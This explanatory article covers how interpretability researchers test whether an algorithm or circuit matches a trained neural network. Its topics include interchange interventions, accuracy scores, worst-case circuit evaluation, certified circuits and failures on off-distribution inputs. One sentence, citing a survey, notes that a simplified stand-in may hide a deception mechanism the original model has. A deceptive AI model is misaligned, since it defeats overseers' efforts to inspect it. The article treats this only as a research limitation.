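# When a High-Level Algorithm Fits a Neural Network Only on Some Inputs

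## How an algorithm is matched to a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic (2025) describe its aim as putting the transformations inside a network into language that people can understand. The description is often an algorithm, a short series of steps and intermediate quantities that the network supposedly goes through between input and output. Researchers repeatedly find that a proposed algorithm agrees with the network on the inputs they first tried but not on an unusual input tried later. Researchers and philosophers disagree about what such a mismatch shows, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how researchers match an algorithm to a network.

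A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in a list of numbers, which may encode a picture or a sentence, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple rule to each sum. One common rule, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The units that hold the results are called neurons, and their values on a given input are called activations. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs on a large set of examples come close to the desired ones. After that, the weights stay fixed.

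The training distribution is the population of inputs from which the training examples came, including how often each kind of input occurs. But the network produces an output for any list of numbers of the right length, however little it resembles those examples.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a trained network, since the weights and layer rules account for everything it does. But a description made of millions of multiplications doesn't help anyone understand the network. A high-level algorithm is supposed to help. Many algorithms can produce the same outputs, so proposing one means claiming that the network also computes particular intermediate quantities in that algorithm.

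### The same-or-different task

A task from research on animals and young children illustrates the procedure. An experimenter shows the subject two pairs of objects, and the subject has to judge whether both pairs have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at this task, while pigeons have shown no success, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025).

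In the simplest version there are four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. The obvious algorithm computes B1, which is 1 if A1 equals A2 and 0 otherwise, and computes B2 from A3 and A4 in the same way. The answer, C, is 1 if B1 equals B2 and 0 otherwise. On the input (1,0,0,1), the two values in each pair differ, so B1 and B2 are both 0 and C is 1.

Written like this, the algorithm is a causal model. It consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from other variables. We can also use a causal model to work out what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value. For example, we intervene on B2 by setting it to a chosen value regardless of A3 and A4, then running the rest of the computation. A neural network is also a causal model, in which the variables are neurons and the weights define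 the mechanisms, so we can ask the same kind of question about it.

Geiger and colleagues give a network for this task that is small enough to check by hand. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output, Y. The neurons of the first hidden layer hold differences between inputs:

- H1 = ReLU(A1 − A2) and H2 = ReLU(A2 − A1)
- H3 = ReLU(A3 − A4) and H4 = ReLU(A4 − A3)

If A1 equals A2, then H1 and H2 are both zero. If not, one of them is positive. Their sum is the distance between A1 and A2, which can go by the name d1, and the sum of H3 and H4 is the distance d2 between A3 and A4. The remaining layers amount to a single formula:

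Y = ReLU(|d1 − d2| − 0.99 × (d1 + d2))

A Y of zero counts as C = 1, and a positive Y counts as C = 0. (The article prints the weight 0.99 without its minus sign. With a plus sign the network would get the answer wrong whenever both pairs differ.)

Comparing the algorithm with the network requires an alignment map, which specifies which part of the network's internal state stands for each of the algorithm's variables. Here the map assigns H1 and H2 to B1, and H3 and H4 to B2. Each variable is 1 when its two neurons have equal values and 0 when they do not.

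### Checking the match by swapping internal states

The standard test is the interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching. A researcher runs the network on one input, the base, while setting part of its internal state to the value that part has on another input, the source. The researcher then makes the matching change in the algorithm and checks whether the two outputs agree.

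If the base is (1,1,0,1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0. If the source is (0,0,1,1), its second pair matches, so its B2 = 1. Replacing the base's B2 with the source's in the algorithm makes B1 and B2 both 1, so C should change from 0 to 1.

In the network, H3 and H4 are 0 and 1 on the base input, so d1 = 0, d2 = 1 and Y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. On the source input, H3 and H4 are both 0. Writing those two zeros into the base run sets d2 to 0, and Y falls to 0.

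| Run | B1 | B2 | C in the algorithm | Y in the network | C read from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1,1,0,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Source (0,0,1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Base with the source's B2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The prediction holds. If Y had stayed at 0.01 after the swap, the algorithm would have failed this check, even though the network gives the right answer on both inputs without the swap. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when interventions on the network have the effects that the matching interventions on the algorithm predict.

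Real networks rarely pass every check, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The small network has sixteen possible inputs, which make 256 combinations of base and source. Its output matches the algorithm's for all 256 swaps of B2 and all 256 swaps of B1, so the IIA is 100%. A pair of neurons with no influence on the output would still score 50% here as a stand-in for B2, because base and source have the same B2 in half of the combinations, and in those cases the swap should not change the output.

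An IIA score is also specific to the set of input pairs it is computed on. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama does addition, explicitly defines the score over a dataset of pairs.

### Why trained networks usually need a rotation

Each variable in the small network has its own neurons because people chose the weights. Training doesn't require this separation, and it usually spreads several variables over the same neurons.

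*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden neurons hold 0.94p − 0.34q and 0.34p + 0.94q, and the output is "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. The network is right on all four inputs. Suppose the alignment map assigns p to the first neuron. With p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source, replacing the base's p with the source's should turn the output to "true". But replacing the first neuron's value gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". The swap fails only because of the choice of axes. The two activations are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and turning the axes by 20 degrees yields new coordinates that equal p and q exactly. A swap along the new p axis, converted back to neuron values, gives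 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the output is "true" as predicted.

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance, so Geiger and colleagues learn it with a method they call distributed alignment search, which adjusts the rotation step by step to raise IIA while the network's weights stay frozen. They tested it on a three-layer network trained on the same-or-different task, with random lists of numbers representing the objects. This network solved the task perfectly, even for objects that did not appear in its training data. Looking for B1 and B2 in separate groups of neurons gave poor results. A brute-force search reached an IIA of 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. With the learned rotation, IIA in the first layer was as high as 1.00, measured on the same data used to learn the rotation.

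The same experiment included two rival algorithms that also answer every case correctly, so outputs alone could not distinguish them. One has B1 as its only intermediate quantity and computes everything else in the last step. It scored up to 0.99, as expected, because it omits B2 but does not contradict B2. The other stores the identity of the first object and makes all comparisons at the end. Its best score was 0.55, close to the score for a site with no influence.

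Rotations are a fairly restricted kind of alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. A high score therefore means little unless we know what kinds of map the researcher allowed.

### Circuits and ablation

Some researchers look for the parts of a network that carry out a task before they propose any steps of an algorithm. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one task. The parts may be large or small. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied language models that can be divided into 234 to 1,188 large components or into more than 200,000 individual neurons. They write that a circuit is usually required to be necessary, meaning that removing it damages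 performance on the task, and sufficient, meaning that it reproduces the behaviour on its own.

Testing either requirement takes ablation, which means removing a part's contribution. A researcher can set the part's activations to zero, to their average over a set of inputs, or to their values on some other input. The choice can matter a good deal. In the small network, setting H3 and H4 to zero makes the network behave as if A3 always equalled A4, so its output is B1, which is correct on the eight inputs where the second pair matches. Each of these neurons averages 0.25 over the sixteen inputs. Setting both to 0.25 makes d2 equal to 0.5, and the output becomes the opposite of B1, which is correct on the other eight inputs. Both ablations show that the two neurons matter, but they produce opposite answers on every input. No input made of 0s and 1s produces the averaged state.

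A rotation is often needed, but ablation can sometimes locate circuits made of single neurons without one. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to singular or plural subjects. About 200 feed-forward neurons were enough to preserve the behaviour almost fully when the other feed-forward neurons were fixed at their averages. Finding a circuit establishes less than finding an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that ablation can show that a network uses some piece of information, but not how.

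### When the match breaks

All of these checks run over a tested domain, which is a set of inputs and how often each one occurs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, argue that researchers should ask for which inputs an algorithm is faithful, not only how well it does on average. They trained the language model GPT-2 small to evaluate formulas of the form "(first and second) or third". One internal site looked like a partial match for the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. It matched well mostly on inputs where "first and second" was false, and on those inputs the final answer has the same truth value as the third statement.

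A related worry is that, even with a perfect score, a variable may exist in the network only on the narrow range of inputs that researchers used to find it. Geiger and colleagues ask what follows if this is the case.

Suppose the small network's weights had come from training on examples containing only 0s and 1s, instead of being set by hand. Researchers test all sixteen inputs and all the swaps, and the algorithm matches the network every time. Then someone enters (0,300,0,1), an off-distribution input, which is one of a kind absent from the tested domain. The algorithm still applies. Both pairs differ, so C should be 1. But in the network, d1 is 300 and d2 is 1, so Y = 299 − 297.99 = 1.01, which counts as C = 0. The network makes this error whenever both pairs differ and one distance is more than 199 times the other.

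On the domain restriction reading, the algorithm still explains how the network handles 0s and 1s. That explanation never covered 300, and the new input only marks where it stops. On the other reading, the network was always subtracting numbers and weighing distances, which gives the same results as testing for equality when the inputs are 0s and 1s. On this view, the new input reveals that the equality algorithm was never the network's mechanism. Both sides can accept every number in the example, since the weights are known and the arithmetic is short. They disagree about what an algorithm must do to count as the mechanism. In a large trained network, nobody has a one-line formula for the output, so they may also disagree about what the network is doing instead.

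## Fit as a measurement over a chosen set of inputs

The equality algorithm matched the small network on all 512 swaps of B1 and B2 but failed on (0,300,0,1). Both results are correct because they measure fit over different sets of inputs. The claim "the algorithm fits the network" is therefore incomplete without a set of inputs, a set of interventions and a way of combining the results into one score. Changing any of these can greatly change the score for the same network.

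### The exact condition

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues call the strictest kind of match an exact transformation. Write M for the network and M* for the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if the following equation holds for every intervention I that the researcher's translation covers:

τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(M*_ω(I))

The symbols have these meanings:

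- I is an intervention on the network. Entering an input also counts as an intervention, because it sets the input neurons to chosen values.
- M_I is the network with that intervention in place, and Solve(M_I) is the list of values that all its neurons then take.
- τ (tau) translates a list of neuron values into values of the algorithm's variables.
- ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm, and M*_ω(I) is the algorithm with that translated intervention in place.

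On the left side of the equation, we run the network and then translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and then run the algorithm. In the earlier swap, I sets the input to (1,1,0,1) and H3 and H4 to zero, and ω translates this into setting the algorithm's input to (1,1,0,1) and B2 to 1. Both sides give B1 = 1, B2 = 1 and C = 1.

The translations τ and ω can both be partial. If they cover only inputs made of 0s and 1s, the equality algorithm is an exact transformation of the small network, and (0,300,0,1) is not a counterexample because it has no translation. If they also cover inputs containing 300, the algorithm is no longer an exact transformation. The definition applies in both cases and does not specify which translation a researcher should use.

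The choice of inputs also limits which interventions have a counterpart in the algorithm. For interchange interventions, Geiger and colleagues translate the state of a group of neurons into a state of the algorithm only if some input produces it. Setting H3 and H4 to their average of 0.25 therefore has no counterpart when the inputs are 0s and 1s.

### Interchange intervention accuracy as an average

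In the same symbols, the definition of IIA is:

IIA = E_{I∼P} [ 1( Out(τ(Solve(M_I))) = Out(Solve(M*_ω(I))) ) ]

Out keeps the value of the output variable and drops the rest. The expression 1(...) equals 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. P is a probability distribution over interchange interventions, so it determines how often each combination of base, source and swapped part occurs. E is the average, weighted by P.

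IIA is weaker than the exact condition because only the outputs have to agree, and a disagreement lowers the score instead of ruling out the match. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

IIA belongs to a larger family of scores. A researcher can choose another measure of the distance between two results, another P, or another summary in place of the average. One example from Geiger and colleagues amounts to comparing the last digit of a sum with the sum of the last digits. For 17 and 25, the first is 2 and the second is 12. The two differ by 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and agree otherwise. If all pairs are equally likely, the average error is 4.5, the median is 0, and the largest is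 10.

### How one network can score 98%, 81% and 25%

The choice of P can matter just as much. Suppose a network follows the algorithm on most inputs, which we call ordinary, but handles the remaining share r in some other way. Suppose also that a swap succeeds exactly when both the base and the source are ordinary. If the researcher draws the two independently from the same set, each is ordinary with probability 1 − r, so the IIA is (1 − r)².

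| Share r of unusual inputs | IIA if every affected swap fails | IIA if half of the affected swaps agree by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 99% |
| 10% | 81% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 62.5% |

The weights are the same in every row and only the mix of test inputs differs, so one network can get all three scores. The last column is often more realistic for tasks with two possible answers, because a wrong account of the mechanism will still predict many outputs correctly. In the small network, for example, if we enter (0,300,0,1) and swap in a second pair that matches, Y is 300 − 297 = 3, which counts as C = 0, as the algorithm predicts.

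A random test may miss very rare inputs. If one input in a thousand is unusual, a test of 1,000 random pairs has about a 14% chance of containing no unusual inputs, and the researcher would then report an IIA of 100%.

We also cannot infer from the score how the failures are distributed across inputs. An IIA of 81% could come from a network that follows the algorithm perfectly on 90% of inputs, or from one where the 19% of swaps that fail are scattered over all the inputs, so that the algorithm holds on no sizeable set of them.

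### Worst cases and rare boundary cases

Another way to measure fit is to score the worst result instead of the average. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) starts from this idea. Its example is a climate model, but its definitions apply to any causal model. For a neural network, the score is the largest distance between the network's translated result and the algorithm's prediction, over all combinations of input and intervention. If this distance is at most α, the algorithm is an approximate abstraction to within α. An α of zero means an exact match.

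If an agreement counts as 0 and a disagreement as 1, the network with unusual inputs has a worst-case distance of 1 whether r is 50% or one in a billion. That is the right measure for someone who needs a guarantee, but it is nearly useless for someone who wants to know how the network usually works, because it doesn't distinguish an algorithm with one exception from an algorithm that is wrong on every input.

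Beckers and colleagues therefore add versions that use probabilities. One averages over inputs but still takes the worst intervention. This doesn't help in the example, because a state copied from an unusual source fails on every base. Another also averages over the different ways of carrying out the same high-level intervention. They give the example of setting a room to 70°F. Someone could reach that average by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but nobody means that by setting the temperature. In the network, many different internal states stand for B2 = 1, and only a few of them come from unusual inputs. If unusual inputs are equally common for each value of B2, the distance falls to 1 − (1 − r)², which is about 2% when r is 1%. A further version reports the probability of an error above a chosen size.

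They also defend leaving things out, writing that in many cases the purpose of an abstraction is to "exclude rare low-level boundary cases" and that the ideal gas law may refer only to equilibrium states. This supports the domain restriction reading, though the comparison makes the case for neural networks look slightly stronger than it is. Physicists can say what equilibrium is without first checking where the gas law works, while researchers who find that an algorithm fails on 2% of swaps often can't describe the inputs responsible.

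### The largest set of inputs without a failure

Early work on neural networks instead looked for the inputs on which the match was perfect. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) studied a version of the language model BERT that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences were artificial and full of words like "every", "no" and "not". The proposed algorithm compares matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results step by step.

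They sampled 1,000 examples that the network got right and tried every ordered pair as base and source, for a million swaps at each internal site. They treated the examples as points and joined two points if the swap worked in both directions. Within a clique, a set of points that are all joined to one another, the algorithm matches the network on every swap. The score was the size of the largest clique they could find. For almost every step of the algorithm, BERT had cliques covering a significant number of the examples, while a simpler network that did poorly on the task had much smaller ones.

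In the example with unusual inputs, the largest clique is the set of ordinary inputs, so this method gives 1 − r, or 90% where IIA gives 81%. The paper explicitly restricts its conclusions to inputs inside the clique, which puts the domain restriction reading into practice.

The researchers chose the clique by looking at which swaps succeeded, so the algorithm could not have failed on it. We can't tell from membership in a clique what its inputs have in common, or whether a new input belongs. The researchers required at least one swap in the clique to be one that should change the output, but a large clique might still consist mostly of swaps that should have no effect. They also left out every input on which the network made a mistake, although those are natural places to look for a different mechanism.

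### Searching for the worst inputs

In 2024 two researchers measured the worst case for three published circuits in small language models. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, took the following tasks:

- **Name completion** (also called indirect object identification, or IOI). GPT-2 small reads "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" and should continue with "Tiffany". The circuit supposedly finds the name that occurs only once.
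- **Docstring.** A four-layer model reads a Python function with partly written documentation and should give the next parameter's name.
- **Greater-than.** GPT-2 small reads a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1694 to 16" and should continue with a number above 94.

For each task they drew 1,000 ordinary ("clean") inputs and 1,000 "corrupted" inputs, and paired every clean input with every corrupted one, making a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the clean input while the rest of the model contributed what it would have on the corrupted input. They compared the circuit's output with the full model's output on the clean input.

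Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the circuit and the model assign the same probability to every possible next word, and it grows as the circuit gives less probability to words that are likely under the model. For example, if the model gives a word a 100% chance and the circuit gives it 1%, the divergence is 4.6 (using natural logarithms).

| Circuit and pairing | Mean | Median | 99th percentile | Maximum |
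|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, free pairing | 5.15 | 5.12 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Name completion, matched pairing | 0.59 | 0.42 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring, free pairing | 3.91 | 3.66 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring, matched pairing | 1.38 | 1.11 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than, free pairing | 2.09 | 2.07 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than, matched pairing | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The researchers who found these circuits had used corrupted inputs that closely resembled the clean ones. In the name task, for instance, both sentences had the same place and object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso deliberately dropped this requirement for their main results. They argued that changing the places and objects should do no harm, because the published explanation of the name circuit doesn't mention them. They added that the model doesn't need the information they removed, and that all the sentences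 still follow the same narrow template.

This is a fair test of the explanation, but a stricter one than the circuit's discoverers had set. With free pairing, the name circuit's median divergence is 5.12, so it does badly on a typical pair as well as on the worst ones. With matched pairing, it does much better on a typical pair, but the maximum divergence is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, so there are a few severe failures even though the average is good. The clean inputs came from the same task in both cases, and only the permitted interventions differed.

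The worst failures of the name circuit often involved romantic objects. The dataset has only eight objects, including a kiss, a necklace and a ring. One of these three appears in eight of the ten worst sentences with matched pairing and in six of the ten with free pairing. The other four free-pairing sentences, including the very worst, involve a basketball. When the researchers grouped all the inputs by object, the circuit again did especially badly on "kiss" and "necklace" at the high percentiles. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may be inactive in most contexts and become active in romantic ones, but they did not test this. The exact divergence values also call for some caution, because in two of the ten worst free pairs the circuit's top answer is still the correct name, which is hard to reconcile with a divergence above 13.

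In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit often answered "file" even though the clean input had no such parameter. These errors seem to come partly from the corrupted input the researchers chose. The greater-than circuit performed best. Its worst cases were years like 1694, which leave few correct answers, and its top answer still matched the model's in all ten.

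A high percentile is a useful compromise between the average and the maximum because we can estimate an upper bound on it from a sample. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that about 1,050 independently sampled inputs are enough for the sample's 99.5th percentile to be an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. A sample, however large, can't give such a bound on the true maximum without further assumptions, because it may have missed a worse input.

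Extreme scores on single inputs can also be misleading. Many papers divide a circuit's score by the gap between the full model and an empty circuit, and this gap can be close to zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes an input on which a circuit of 31 connections had an unfaithfulness score of 0.267 and a larger circuit scored about 80. The larger circuit's outputs were not wildly different from the model's. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), this kind of division put one estimate of pure sampling noise at roughly 122 percentage points. The KL divergence isn't divided this way, so this problem doesn't explain the 2024 results.

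*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found a larger and more easily described group of failures among the prompts that the full model answers incorrectly. The paper tested four circuits for the name task, replacing everything outside each circuit with averages. The circuits chose the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of the prompts it got wrong. There are only two names to choose from, so when a circuit disagrees with the model on a prompt the model got wrong, the circuit's answer is correct.

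When a model rarely makes errors, a circuit's failure to reproduce them barely affects its overall average. GPT-2 small made 225 errors on one test set of 26,000 prompts. At that rate, the original hand-built circuit, which matches 99.5% of the model's correct answers and 15.2% of its errors, would agree with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts. But the rarity of errors doesn't fully explain why circuits miss them. Gemma was wrong on 38.4% of the hard science questions that Zhang and colleagues used to find a circuit, and one such circuit preserved 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

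### What a certificate covers

Some researchers now try to prove that a circuit is reliable instead of sampling more inputs. The proofs cover different things, which readers can miss when the circuits are all called "certified".

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit agrees with its network near a finite set of images. They surround each image with a small region that contains every input within a fixed distance. The circuit passes if its output stays within a chosen tolerance of the network's at every point of every region. To check this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and run a verification program on it. They can also prove that the circuit stays within the tolerance when the parts of the network outside it take any values that inputs in a region could produce. These proofs cover the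 worst case only within the chosen regions, and so far only for small image models.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address another problem. The circuit that a search method finds can depend heavily on the examples it starts from, and replacing a few photographs of crocodiles with other photographs of crocodiles may produce a different "crocodile circuit". Their method works with any search method and has three steps:

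1. Delete each example with probability p, run the search on the examples that remain, and repeat this 1,000 times.
2. Keep a part of the network if the runs show that the search includes it with probability above a threshold t. Leave it out if they show the same for excluding it. Otherwise abstain, which in practice also leaves the part out of the circuit.
3. Compute the radius R = log(1.5 − t) / log p, rounded down.

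The method guarantees with 99.9% confidence that its decision about every part on which it did not abstain stays the same after any R edits to the examples. An edit adds, removes or replaces one example. For images, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and t = 0.95, so R is log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, which rounds down to a single edit to a set of 50 images. For language tasks, they reached values of R up to 59, but this required a deletion rate of 99%. With 100 prompts, each run of the search then uses one on average.

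The certificate covers which parts belong to the circuit, not whether the circuit behaves like the network, on the original examples or on any others. The paper also tested certified circuits on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that people selected because standard image classifiers get them wrong. The full network labelled 7% of them correctly, while the certified circuits reached 94%. Anani and colleagues count this as evidence that the circuits capture the right concepts, and it may be. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. The circuits also fit the network very poorly on these photographs, because circuit and network must disagree on at least 87% of them.

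Photographs like these are also far outside the radius. An edit distance of 1 allows one new image among the 50, while ImageNet-A replaces all of them with images of a different kind. The circuits' performance on ImageNet-A is therefore a measurement on one more set of inputs, and the guarantee does not cover it.

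## Off-distribution, adversarial and counterfactual inputs

A failure outside the tested domain supports different conclusions depending on how the input was obtained. For example, people chose the ImageNet-A photographs for their difficulty, so the network's 7% accuracy on them doesn't measure how often it fails on photographs in general.

### Sampled, searched-for and altered inputs

Researchers usually get off-distribution inputs by sampling from another population, such as longer sentences or a different programming language. This lets them estimate how often the algorithm fails, but only on that population. Adversarial inputs come from a search for failures, so they show that failures exist but not how common they are. An input can be both off-distribution and adversarial, because the first term describes where it comes from and the second describes how someone found it. An input can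 also be adversarial without being off-distribution. For example, the sentences on which the name circuit does worst fit the same template as all the others.

The small same-or-different network gets (0,300,0,1) wrong, and a search for failures could easily find this input. If we draw four whole numbers from 0 to 300 at random, the network fails only when one pair differs by exactly 1 and the other by at least 200, which happens for about one input in 660. If each number is 0, 1 or 300 with equal probability, the network fails on about 20% of inputs. Both distributions include the same adversarial input, so finding it doesn't tell us how often the network fails. To estimate that, we need a sample from the distribution we care about.

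One meaning of "counterfactual input" is an input altered in one respect. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses such inputs to test language models' explanations of their own answers. An explanation passes if it helps an observer predict how the model will answer a slightly different question. Altered inputs are also useful for finding out why an algorithm stops matching a network. The small network gets (0,1,0,1) right and (0,300,0,1) wrong, and the two inputs differ only in the size of one number. Size wouldn't matter if the network only tested for equality, so this pair shows that the algorithm leaves out the effect of size.

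"Counterfactual input" can also mean the source input of an interchange intervention. In that case, the base and source inputs may both be ordinary, and any departure from the tested domain happens inside the network.

### A network that matches brackets

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested the same networks on several kinds of sampled input. The networks were small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on sequences of nested brackets with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 brackets open at once.

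The task was to predict closing brackets. After "([]", for example, the round bracket is still open, so the next closing bracket must be round. The depth at any position is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed, so the depths at these three symbols are 1, 2 and 1. The network can find the right answer by looking for the most recent opening bracket at the current depth.

The networks had two layers with one attention head each. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position, compares it with a key vector at each position up to that one, and takes information mostly from the positions that match best. The first layer's head seemed to compute the depth and the second layer's head to find the matching bracket. This closely resembles an algorithm that other researchers had written by hand.

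Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second head in three ways and compared each simplified stand-in with the original network:

- **Projection.** They found the few directions that captured most of the keys and queries from 1,000 training sentences, and discarded the rest.
- **Clustering.** They sorted the keys and queries into groups and replaced each one with the centre of its group.
- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the weight to the best-matching position. Unlike the other two, this change doesn't depend on any data.

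Each test set had 20,000 sentences. A sentence's structure is its pattern of opening and closing brackets regardless of type, so "([])" and "{()}" have the same structure. One test set reused structures from training with different bracket types, others had new structures, and another had sentences nested more deeply than any in training. The scores covered only closing brackets at least 10 positions after their matching opening brackets.

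With the keys and queries reduced to four dimensions, the stand-in gave the same answer as the original on nearly 100% of the seen structures. On unseen structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the stand-in often gave a different answer. The stand-in with one-hot attention was faithful to the original on both. On more deeply nested inputs, the original scored only about 75%, and the one-hot stand-in did slightly better. In some of these cases, the original head gave the most weight to the right bracket but too much to others, an error that one-hot attention removes.

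The four-dimensional stand-in failed on sentences with unseen structures, even though such sentences are typical of the training distribution. Random sentences rarely repeat a structure, so almost all new sentences drawn in the same way as the training set also have unseen structures. On such a sample, Friedman and colleagues got nearly the same results as on the longer sentences with unseen structures. The stand-in's near-perfect score came from the sentences with seen structures, which were unusual and easy because none had more than 30 symbols. Only the depth test clearly used inputs from outside the training distribution.

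The researchers repeated the projection on larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. These networks had four layers with four attention heads each and were trained on Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. The researchers simplified one head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only characters the original network predicted correctly. Predictions stayed the same more often on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement was not visibly different on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because bracket types in real code are also predictable from the surrounding text.

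The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head seemed to help copy earlier text by finding a previous occurrence of the current characters and looking at what came next. Copying needs precise attention, whereas the network can often predict spaces and keywords from nearby characters.

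### Errors by the network and errors about the network

A report that "the model fails off-distribution" can mean that the network gets the task wrong or that the algorithm mispredicts the network. Either failure can happen without the other.

*Faithful to What?* (2025) found that, in simple prediction tasks, linear formulas could closely match a network's outputs but predict the data less well than the network did. In some cases, these formulas also did worse than a linear formula fitted directly to the data.

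An algorithm can match a network even on inputs the network gets wrong, by making the same mistake. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) studied transformers designed so that what they learn can be extracted as readable Python code. One extracted program correctly counts seven occurrences of an item but gives a wrong answer because seven isn't among its answer labels. The code explains the error completely, and the researchers used similar diagnoses to decide which training examples to add.

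| | Algorithm or stand-in predicts the network's answer | Algorithm or stand-in mispredicts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Network gets the task right** | Four-dimensional projection on seen bracket structures | Four-dimensional projection on many unseen structures |
| **Network gets the task wrong** | Extracted program on an item that occurs seven times | One-hot attention on deep brackets that only the original gets wrong |

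An error in the bottom left cell is evidence for the algorithm, because a specific wrong answer is much harder to predict by luck than a correct one. Correct answers do little to separate rival algorithms, as with the three that solved the earlier same-or-different task. With 20 bracket types, each question has 19 wrong answers, so if errors were spread evenly, two unrelated procedures that were both wrong would agree about once in 19 times. An algorithm that repeatedly gives the same wrong answers as the network has probably captured their cause.

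Some algorithms can't have this kind of support. The equality algorithm always gives the correct answer, so it mispredicts the small network's output whenever the network makes a mistake. The input (0,300,0,1) belongs in the bottom right cell.

Friedman and colleagues found weaker evidence of a shared error. When the original network was wrong about shallower brackets, its second head usually attended to brackets two levels too deep or too shallow. The eight-dimensional stand-in did the same. Both strongly represented whether a depth was odd or even, which explains why they confused depths two apart. The errors matched in type but not sentence by sentence. The match also broke down past depth 10, and at depths 11 and 12 the stand-in did poorly where the original often succeeded.

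### Newer stand-ins

Researchers now often use sparse autoencoders and transcoders as stand-ins for parts of a language model. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an internal state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder does the same for the output of a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. Researchers give the features names such as "pathogen" and use these named features to explain the model.

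*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes what it calls the proxy fidelity problem. Two networks can produce the same outputs with different algorithms, so a stand-in for a network may contain circuits that the original lacks and may be missing circuits that the original has. If researchers find no mechanism for deception in the stand-in, they can't conclude that the original has none. For future work, the survey suggests testing stand-ins with interchange interventions and proving limits on how much the two computations can differ when the reconstruction is good.

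Friedman and colleagues suggested that the gaps might shrink if researchers also fitted their simplifications to off-distribution data. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this with dictionaries of features in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. New kinds of text change the directions in which a model's activations are strongest, so a dictionary learned from ordinary text no longer covers them well. Their method rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and refits it, using about 2,000 unlabelled activation vectors.

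The test prompts were designed to make models hallucinate. They were called adversarial, although nobody had searched for prompts on which the dictionary failed. Replacing GPT-2 small's own activations with a transcoder's output changed the model's prediction loss by 0.047 before the adjustment and 0.001 after it. For Pythia-1.4B, the change fell only from 0.035 to 0.028. With rotation alone, one measure of how much the main features matter fell from 0.74 to 0.44, so misaligned directions are only part of the problem.

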